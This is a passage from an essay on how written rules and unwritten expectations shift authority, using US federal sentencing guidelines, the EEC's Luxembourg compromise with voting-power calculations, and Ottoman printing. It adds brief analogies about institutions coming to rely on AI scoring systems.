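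In the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, Congress created the U.S. Sentencing Commission to write guidelines that would make sentences more uniform. Once the guidelines took effect in November 1987, a judge had to work out the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's criminal record, look up the matching range and choose a sentence within it, unless the case met narrow conditions for an exception.

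Stith's *The Arc of the Pendulum* (2008) explains how the sentencing guidelines increased prosecutors' power over sentences. Suppose a man has sold drugs, and the range is 57 to 71 months for the full amount but 37 to 46 months for part of it. The prosecutor offers to mention only the smaller amount if he pleads guilty. Under the old system, he might have refused, gone to trial and hoped the judge would give him 40 months anyway. Under the guidelines, a judge who learned of the full amount would normally have to give him at least 57, so he has much more reason to accept.

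Prosecutors also controlled the most important exception. A judge could go below the range for a defendant who helped to convict someone else, but only if the prosecutor requested it. Sentences reduced in this way rose from less than 6 per cent of the total in 1991 to more than 19 per cent in 1994. Stith defines discretion as the authority not to use a power one has. Much of what prosecutors gained was discretion in this sense, because severe guidelines made their offers to hold back more valuable.

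Congress and the Commission had foreseen that prosecutors could control sentences through the charge, so the Commission told judges to consider what the defendant had actually done, including related uncharged crimes. But judges learned about the crime mostly from the prosecutor and the defence, and if they had agreed on a milder version, probation officers and judges rarely had a reason to look further. Stith cites an early interview study in which, in about a third of cases, prosecutors left out something that should have lengthened the sentence. In 1989, the Justice Department ordered its prosecutors to charge "the most serious, readily provable offense", but it had no way to check thousands of plea agreements.

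### Measured effects and what remains in dispute

By Stith's figures, the average prison sentence rose from 28 months in 1986 to 50 months between 1989 and 1996. The share of convictions that followed a trial fell from more than 12 per cent before the guidelines to just over 8 per cent in 1996 and less than 5 per cent after 2000.

The guidelines had less effect on sentencing disparity, which they were mainly meant to reduce. A study Stith co-wrote used the random assignment of cases to judges and found that the average difference between judges' sentences fell from about five months to about four. The Commission estimated that, among judges who served both before and after the guidelines, the share of variation in sentences due to some judges being generally harsher than others fell from 2.32 to 1.24 per cent. But it also found that regional differences had grown in drug cases and that plea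 bargaining was bringing disparity back.

Researchers disagree about how much power moved from judges to prosecutors. Vance and Oleson point out in *Displaced Discretion* that most studies use data that begin at conviction, after the prosecutor has chosen the charge. In the 1980s Congress also passed mandatory minimum sentences for many drug crimes, which give prosecutors more power in the same way. The fall in trials is good evidence that defendants had more reason to plead guilty, but it doesn't show how much of that came from the guidelines.

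Rehavi and Starr, in *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*, avoided the problem of data that begin late in the process by following cases from arrest onwards. Black defendants received sentences almost 10 per cent longer than those of comparable white defendants arrested for the same crimes. Prosecutors' initial charges explained most of the gap, especially charges that carried a mandatory minimum. A study of judges alone would have missed this. If a prosecutor charges one of two similar men more severely, the two have different guideline ranges, so a researcher who compares only men with the same range will not compare these two.

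### After the guidelines became advisory

In 2003, Congress tightened the guidelines further. The new law also gave prosecutors control over part of the sentence reduction for defendants who accept responsibility, according to *Racial disparity in the wake of the Booker/Fanfan decision*. In January 2005, the Supreme Court ruled in United States v. Booker that mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because they let judges lengthen sentences based on facts no jury had found. The Court kept the guidelines but made them advisory.

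The table shows how often judges have followed the sentencing guidelines. The figures come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's 2004 review, its 2005 count of the first 8,969 cases after the ruling, its *Booker Report 2012* and its *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*.

| | Within the range | Below it at the prosecutor's request | Below it for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s, before Booker | about 64% | 17.1% | 18.3% |
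| First weeks after Booker | 61.4% | 22.4% | 14.4% |
| Fiscal year 2011 | 52.0% | 27.5% | 18.6% |
| Fiscal year 2025 | 51.5% | 25.2% | 18.6% |

The first row overstates how independent judges were. At the time, the Commission counted a lower sentence as the prosecutor's request only if it rewarded the defendant for helping to convict others. It later found that about 40 per cent of the other lower sentences also had some benefit to the government among their stated reasons. If we count those as prosecutors' requests too, judges went below the range on their own initiative in about 11 per cent of cases before Booker, compared with 18.6 per cent in 2011 and 2025. So judges regained some power, but prosecutors still request more of the lower sentences than judges decide on alone.

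The national figure fell to 41.9 per cent in 2022 before it recovered. It also depends on which crimes come to court. In 2025, judges stayed within the range in 69.8 per cent of immigration cases but only 29.0 per cent of drug trafficking cases. Immigration made up more than a third of all cases that year, and without those cases the overall figure would have been about 40 per cent.

Even judges who depart from the guideline range usually start from it. From December 2007 to September 2011, the average sentence was 49 months and the average guideline minimum was 59, compared with 54 and 63 in the three years before. The U.S. Sentencing Commission concluded that the guidelines' influence had stayed fairly stable overall, though it had weakened for fraud and child pornography. Staying within the range also gives judges some protection from being overruled, because, as the Commission notes,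 the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that appeal courts may presume such a sentence to be reasonable. Kentucky's bail recommendations may have given judges similar protection from blame.

Trials did not become common again after Booker, and in fiscal 2011, 96.7 per cent of federal defendants pleaded guilty. Booker left mandatory minimums in place, and a prosecutor who can threaten a ten-year minimum does not need binding guidelines to get a plea. Lawyers had also grown used to settling cases over 17 years, so it's hard to tell how much of the high plea rate was habit.

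Researchers still disagree about whether Booker made sentencing less fair. The Commission reported that racial disparity grew after judges gained more discretion. *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (2013) objects that such findings treat the guideline range as given, although prosecutors help determine it through charges, plea bargains and the facts they present. The Commission's researchers defended their approach in *Why Judges Matter at Sentencing* (2013). Both sides could be partly right, since judges and prosecutors could each add to the disparity.

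### Relying on someone else's judgement

The American Medical Association could not license doctors, rating agencies could not set brokers' capital requirements, and prosecutors could not pass sentences. These groups gained power because the officials who made those decisions had to rely on what the groups supplied, or chose to. Formal authority stayed with the officials, so someone who looked only at who signed licences or pronounced sentences would have seen no change.

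Not all the beneficiaries sought this power. The AMA probably wanted fewer competitors, but Stith argues that neither Congress nor the reformers meant to strengthen prosecutors, and some of them tried to prevent it. The stated aims of better doctors, solvent brokers and equal sentences were all reasonable, and the first seems to have been at least partly achieved. So we can't predict much about where power will go from good intentions or good results. It is more useful to ask whose judgment others will have to accept under the new rule, and whether they could refuse it.

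That also helps to explain why some reversals went further than others. Booker let judges rely on their own view of a case, and they left the guidelines most often where they seem to have thought the ranges too harsh. The SEC had no view of its own on thousands of bonds, so it had to find a replacement for the agencies' ratings before it could stop relying on them. The people who had lost out did not automatically recover when a rule changed. A medical school that closed in 1912, for example, no longer had the building, teachers or former students it would need to reopen.

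A regulator could repeat the SEC's mistake with AI. Suppose the state let banks in the inspector's town hold less capital against loans to shops with a high score from an approved AI system. A bank that trusted the inspector more would have to hold extra capital to lend on her judgement. If the score later proved unreliable, the state would need another way to tell safe loans from risky ones, and by then the inspector might have retired. Letting banks use any assessment that meets a published standard of accuracy, including hers, from the start would keep the firm's score from becoming as indispensable.

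We can't infer from these three cases how often written rules have such effects, because the cases are well known precisely for moving so much power. Judges mostly ignored Virginia's sentencing recommendations, for example. The three cases are better evidence about what makes a shift large. In all of them, ignoring the new source of judgement had serious consequences, whether a useless diploma, a need for extra capital or a reversal on appeal.

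## Historical cases in which unwritten expectations moved authority

The sentencing guidelines were published, so anyone could look up how far they bound a judge. In January 1966, the six members of the European Economic Community (EEC), a forerunner of the European Union, may have given one another a veto over its laws without changing its treaty. Researchers still disagree about how much power this shifted, but the Community's voting rules are simple enough that we can work out how much it could have shifted.

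### A vote that never mattered

The Council of Ministers, in which each member government had a seat, adopted the EEC's laws. Where the 1957 treaty called for weighted voting, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission, which drafted the laws, needed 12 of the 17 votes.

The Banzhaf index measures a member's power by how often its vote would turn a losing coalition into a winning one. If $s_i$ is the number of coalitions for which member $i$ does this, its index is its share of the total:

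$$B_i=\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

France makes the difference when the states already in favour have between 8 and 11 votes. Leaving Luxembourg aside, this happens in five cases: Germany and Italy alone, Germany and Italy with either Belgium or the Netherlands, and either Germany or Italy with both Belgium and the Netherlands. Luxembourg can be for or against in each, so there are ten cases in total. Belgium makes the difference when the others in favour have 10 or 11 votes, which requires the Netherlands and two of the three large states, France, Germany and Italy. There are three such pairs, so there are six cases with Luxembourg for or against. Luxembourg would make the difference only if the others in favour had exactly 11 votes, which is impossible because each of them has an even number of votes.

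The total is 3 × 10 + 2 × 6 = 42, so each large state has an index of 10/42 (5/21), Belgium and the Netherlands each have 6/42 (1/7), and Luxembourg has zero. *From Rome to Lisbon and Beyond* (Antonakakis, Badinger and Reuter, 2014) gives the same values as percentages.

*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that Luxembourg was powerless only in votes on Commission proposals. Other weighted votes also required the approval of at least four states. France, Germany and Italy together had the 12 votes needed but were only three states, so Luxembourg could complete their majority. Its voting power index under this rule was still only 1/42.

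### The Luxembourg compromise

The treaty introduced majority voting in stages, and for many subjects it was due to replace unanimity on 1 January 1966. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, objected to this and to a plan that would have given the Commission and the European Parliament more power over the budget. In July 1965, France began a six-month boycott of the Council.

The boycott ended with an agreement in Luxembourg on 29 January 1966, reprinted in CVCE's *The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)*. If a decision could be made by majority vote but "very important interests" of a member were at stake, the ministers would try, within a reasonable time, to find a solution everyone could accept. France added that discussion must then continue until they all agreed. The other five governments did not accept this, and all six noted "a divergence of views" about what to do if they failed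 to agree.

None of this changed the law. A British minister told Parliament that the compromise was "a practical understanding" that did not formally modify the treaties (Hansard, 1974). A table in CVCE's *Evolution of the vote by qualified majority within the Council* shows that the vote weights also stayed the same until new members joined in 1973.

After the Luxembourg Compromise, a minister who could outvote Luxembourg might hold back, because the others would blame him or because he would want the same protection next time. Nobody had defined a "very important interest", so each government decided for itself what counted as one. CVCE describes how governments came to treat the compromise as a veto, sometimes on minor issues.

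If every government honours such a veto, a proposal passes only when all six agree. Each state's vote then changes the outcome in only one case, when the other five are in favour, so each has an index of 1/6. The table compares this with the treaty's rule for Commission proposals and includes two related measures by the sociologist James Coleman, which Antonakakis and colleagues also use. Power to prevent is the share of winning coalitions that a state could defeat by changing its vote, and power to initiate is the share of losing coalitions that it could turn into winning ones.

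| | France, Germany, Italy (each) | Belgium, Netherlands (each) | Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf index, treaty rule | 23.8% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Banzhaf index, veto for all | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Power to prevent, treaty rule | 71% | 43% | 0% |
| Power to prevent, veto for all | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Power to initiate, treaty rule | 20% | 12% | 0% |
| Power to initiate, veto for all | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

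De Gaulle mainly wanted to stop laws that France opposed, and the veto he had demanded raised France's power to do that from 71 to 100 per cent. Governments that wanted new laws found them harder to pass, because any one of the other five could now block them. France lost power by the Banzhaf index, but the index measures only each country's share of a total, and it gives the same weight to stopping a law as to passing one.

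A calculation based only on the treaty misses the effect of the compromise. Antonakakis and colleagues note that, on an extreme reading, the compromise gave every state equal power, but they leave it out of their figures because most lawyers consider it a political declaration. Their table therefore gives Luxembourg zero power from 1958 to 1972. They reasonably warn readers to bear the compromise in mind. Still, the result depends on which rule the researcher puts into the formula, much as an AI system's measure of human power depends on the norms in its model of human behaviour.

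A different understanding could also have given Luxembourg power. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* supposes that Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, which already had close economic ties, agreed on a position by majority vote among themselves and then cast their five votes together. Luxembourg would then have had as much power as Belgium, with an index of 1/9. The paper infers this arrangement from the three countries' history, not from records of how they voted.

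### How often the veto governed decisions

According to the usual account, the Luxembourg Compromise paralysed the European Community for about two decades. Teasdale estimated that governments formally invoked it "perhaps only 10 times in the 15 years after 1966" (quoted in Golub and Ovádek, 2024, *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*). Teasdale thought it had a far larger effect without anyone invoking it, because hundreds of proposals made no progress once a single state objected.

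The records can't settle this. Neither the British government nor the Council's secretariat kept a formal list of invocations (Hansard 1999). A minister said that many decisions had been put off because one or more states objected, but that nobody could clearly separate formal uses of the compromise from tacit ones (Hansard 1986). Estimates of majority votes also conflict. A former Belgian ambassador counted six to ten from 1966 to 1974 and about 35 over the next five years, while the Commission reported that majority voting had become standard practice by 1977.

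Even an exact count of votes would not show whether the Council was following the treaty's majority rules or letting every state veto, because a government that expects to lose may give way before anyone calls a vote. Golub's *In the Shadow of the Vote?* (1999) therefore measured how long proposals took. If every state really had a veto, proposals that legally needed only a majority should have been as slow as those that needed unanimity. But among directives, the Community's most important type of law, those proposed under majority rules between 1974 and 1979 took 74 per cent less time than comparable ones that needed unanimity.

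Golub and Ovádek found a similar pattern in 1,616 proposals of all types from 1973 to 1976, about 70 per cent of which legally needed only a majority. Among proposals still waiting after a year, those under majority rules were being adopted at more than twice the rate of the others. The Commission listed only five proposals in 1974 that governments were improperly blocking with veto threats.

This is strong evidence against a general veto but weaker evidence about the cases the compromise was meant for, since a Council could vote freely on lawnmowers and still refuse to outvote France on farm policy. The treaty may also have reserved unanimity for the most contentious subjects, on which decisions would be slower under any rule. Golub replies that many important proposals fell under majority rules, but he did not grade proposals by importance. He also accepts that proposals under those rules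 might have passed even faster without the compromise.

The data do not include laws that nobody proposed. CVCE argues that the compromise in practice limited the Commission's right to propose legislation. If officials dropped ideas because they expected one government to veto them, there would be no delay to measure. Both datasets also start in the 1970s, so they cannot be used to compare the Council before and after 1966.

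The answer probably lies between the two accounts. If governments honoured the veto on one decision in ten and followed the treaty's weights on the rest, Luxembourg's average index would be 1/60, or 1.7 per cent. That figure would understate Luxembourg's gain, because the index counts all decisions equally and the veto would cover the ones that mattered most to Luxembourg.

### The return of majority voting

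In December 1974, the member states' leaders agreed in Paris to renounce the practice of requiring unanimous consent for every decision. Golub and Ovádek found that the agreement had no effect. The Commission did not propose more laws under majority rules afterwards, and those rules sped up decisions by about as much as before. Golub and Ovádek argue that this was because the veto had constrained decisions little to begin with, whereas the usual account is that it was too entrenched for a declaration to remove.

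The veto failed publicly in May 1982, when Britain invoked the Luxembourg compromise and the Council took a decision by majority anyway on 18 May. *Voting in the Council of Ministers of the European Communities* (Deniau, 1984) singles out that decision as important. A month later, the British government described the compromise as "not a legal document" (Hansard, 1982), but its legal status had been the same when other governments respected it.

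Majority votes then became much more common. Koenig and Braeuninger (1998) report that the Council adopted 40 proposals by qualified majority in 1986, three times as many as in 1985. The Single European Act, which extended majority voting to many more subjects, came into force only in July 1987. So governments seem to have changed their practice before the new rules required it, perhaps because negotiating the Act had shown each that the others were ready to vote. Golub doubts that this was a turning point, because he found no sign that decisions became faster after 1987.

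No one has formally repealed the compromise. Antonakakis and colleagues cite one lawyer who says France relied on it in 1993 and 2008 and Poland in 2006, and another who says it is now obsolete.

### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

Printing supposedly threatened the authority of religious scholars in the Ottoman Empire. It spread across Europe within decades of 1450, but the Ottoman state did not officially approve printing in Turkish, then written in Arabic script, until the 18th century. The state had adopted new military technology quickly, so the delay can't be due to a general dislike of foreign inventions.

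In *The political economy of mass printing*, Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2012) attribute the difference to each technology's effect on the people who gave the sultan's rule its legitimacy. Subjects are cheaper to tax when they think their ruler is legitimate. Religious authorities provided much of this legitimacy in the Ottoman Empire, and printing would have weakened them.

Suppose printing would add 5 to a sultan's revenue but reduce the scholars' influence so much that he would have to spend 15 more on collecting taxes. He would lose 10 by allowing it. Guns that also add 5, without reducing the scholars' influence, are worth adopting at once. If leading families in the provinces then begin to vouch for him too, and losing some of the scholars' support would now cost him only 3, he gains 2 by allowing the press.

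*Political Legitimacy and Technology Adoption* (2011), by the same economists, adds the condition that the technology must not also weaken the new source of legitimacy. They argue that European rulers had less to lose from the printing press because their legitimizing relationship with religious authorities had broken down more than a century before it appeared.

The model shows how people whose power depends on recognition can keep out a rival technology without any formal say over it. The scholars don't need the right to forbid printing, because the sultan protects their standing for his own sake. The contrast with guns is useful because it compares two technologies under the same rulers and religion. But military need might explain the difference without legitimacy, since an army without guns loses battles, while a state can do without printed books for a long time.

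### Whether there was a ban

The historian Kathryn Schwartz questions what the model is supposed to explain. Her *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) traces the common claim that two sultans banned printing to a rumour in early modern Europe, which Ottoman writers adopted in the 19th century and historians repeated in the 20th. In a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), she argues that the available sources do not support the claim of a ban. She suggests that Europeans believed the Ottomans were backward and wanted a reason why they did not print.

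*Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009) quotes an early European account claiming that the Ottomans would not print because they thought their scriptures would no longer be scriptures if printed. According to the account, they also refused public clocks for fear of weakening the authority of the muezzins, who call people to prayer. This is an outsider's report of Ottoman motives, so Schwartz's criticism may well apply. Even if the account is accurate, it describes a widespread attitude rather than an order from the sultan. Printing was also present in the empire, since Jewish printers worked in Istanbul from the 15th century.

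Coşgel and colleagues describe heavy regulation and late approval, so their model doesn't require a ban, only that rulers held printing back. If nobody applied to print in Turkish because readers were content with manuscripts, then the sultans weren't holding it back.

The slow spread of printing after official approval also suggests that permission was not the only obstacle. In 1727, Sultan Ahmed III issued a decree in favour of printing, in which he listed ten of its benefits and expected books to "become numerous", according to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*. But Ayalon dates the real start of printing in the empire's Turkish- and Arabic-speaking parts to the following century. In Cairo, the government began printing in the 1820s and commercial presses followed in the 1850s, both alongside a long-established manuscript trade, according to Schwartz's *Meaningful Mediums*.

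Dating the change from the decree would therefore place it about a century too early. The decree alone did not create demand for printed books or give publishers a reason to print them. The delay is evidence against the simple story that rulers blocked a technology everyone wanted, though earlier sultans may still have discouraged it. To test the model, historians would need records of printers whom officials turned away and evidence that the sultan's sources of legitimacy changed before 1727. Inferring that change from the decree would assume what the model is meant to explain.

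### Speed, reversal and warning signs

Majority votes in the Council tripled within a year, whereas about a century passed between the sultan's decree and regular printing. One plausible reason is that printing required more people to change their expectations. A minister can see immediately whether the others are willing to outvote someone, while a bookseller in Cairo has to guess what thousands of strangers will buy and also needs paper, type and a press for each book. By this reasoning, a few large banks could abandon the shop inspector's certificate faster than hundreds of small landlords could.

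The Council could return to voting fairly easily because five governments had refused to accept a French veto in 1966, and the treaty's majority rules were still in place. The medical schools that closed after Flexner's report had no similar rules to fall back on. Keeping an old procedure formally in place makes it easier to restore the power that came with it, provided that people still know how to use the procedure, but doesn't restore that power by itself.

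Official texts gave little warning of the change. A newspaper report of 31 January 1966, reprinted in CVCE's *The EEC's majority-voting principle continues to be a matter of dispute*, correctly said that the governments had reached no agreement on the main point. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the treaty's rule would apply. General impressions were also unreliable. By 1974 most governments thought that members were abusing the veto, but the Commission could name only five blocked proposals.

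Better signs would have been how long proposals waited, how often a chairman dropped a vote after one minister objected, and which ideas officials abandoned before proposing them. Most of this was never recorded. An office that introduces an AI agent could keep such records from the start, for example by noting when a caseworker considered overruling the agent and decided not to.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

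Like the three American rules, these two cases are famous because something striking happened, or seemed to, so they can't show how often such shifts occur. They are also a poor guide to what causes the shifts.

A historian who studies only the informal agreements that shifted power could wrongly conclude that backing from a powerful state makes such agreements work. Suppose governments make 100 informal agreements, 10 of them shift power, and powerful states back 8 of those 10. If powerful states also back 72 of the 90 that change nothing, then 8 of the 80 backed agreements shift power, as do 2 of the 20 others, which is 10 per cent in each group.

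Golub and Ovádek argue that the Paris declaration of 1974 had better prospects than the 1966 compromise, because governments broadly agreed on it, it promised faster decisions and the Commission supported it. It still had no measurable effect. Far fewer people have heard of it than of the compromise, so a historian who relied on well-known cases would miss it.

Their own research also shows that a well-chosen example can mislead. In May 1975, a senior Commission official wrote in a memo that the declaration was helping a proposal to cut tariffs on farm and fish products. According to the memo, Ireland, alone in opposing some of the cuts, had softened its position because it faced a possible vote. The Council's archives, however, show that Ireland won higher tariffs on mackerel and herring than the Commission had proposed, and that the Council finally adopted the law under an article that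 required unanimity.

Golub and Ovádek then examined 27 similar proposals and found no other mention of the declaration. The Council switched 10 of 11 such proposals from majority voting to unanimity before Paris and 9 of 10 afterwards. Golub and Ovádek turned to the 1,616 proposals because even these tariff cases might not have been typical.

Another problem with the Ottoman case is that Europe's experience shaped the question historians ask. Schwartz argues in *Book history, print, and the Middle East* that the field grew out of research on European printing and so concentrated on when the Middle East began to print. Asking why the Ottomans were late takes Europe's timing as normal. The Ottoman Empire also differed from Europe in script, book trade and much else besides the source of its rulers' legitimacy, so comparing the two can't isolate one cause.

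Researchers would get a fairer sample by choosing cases before anyone knows the outcome. They could list every council that buys an AI scoring system in a given year, record whose approval banks and landlords rely on then, and check all of the councils again five years later, including those where nothing had changed.
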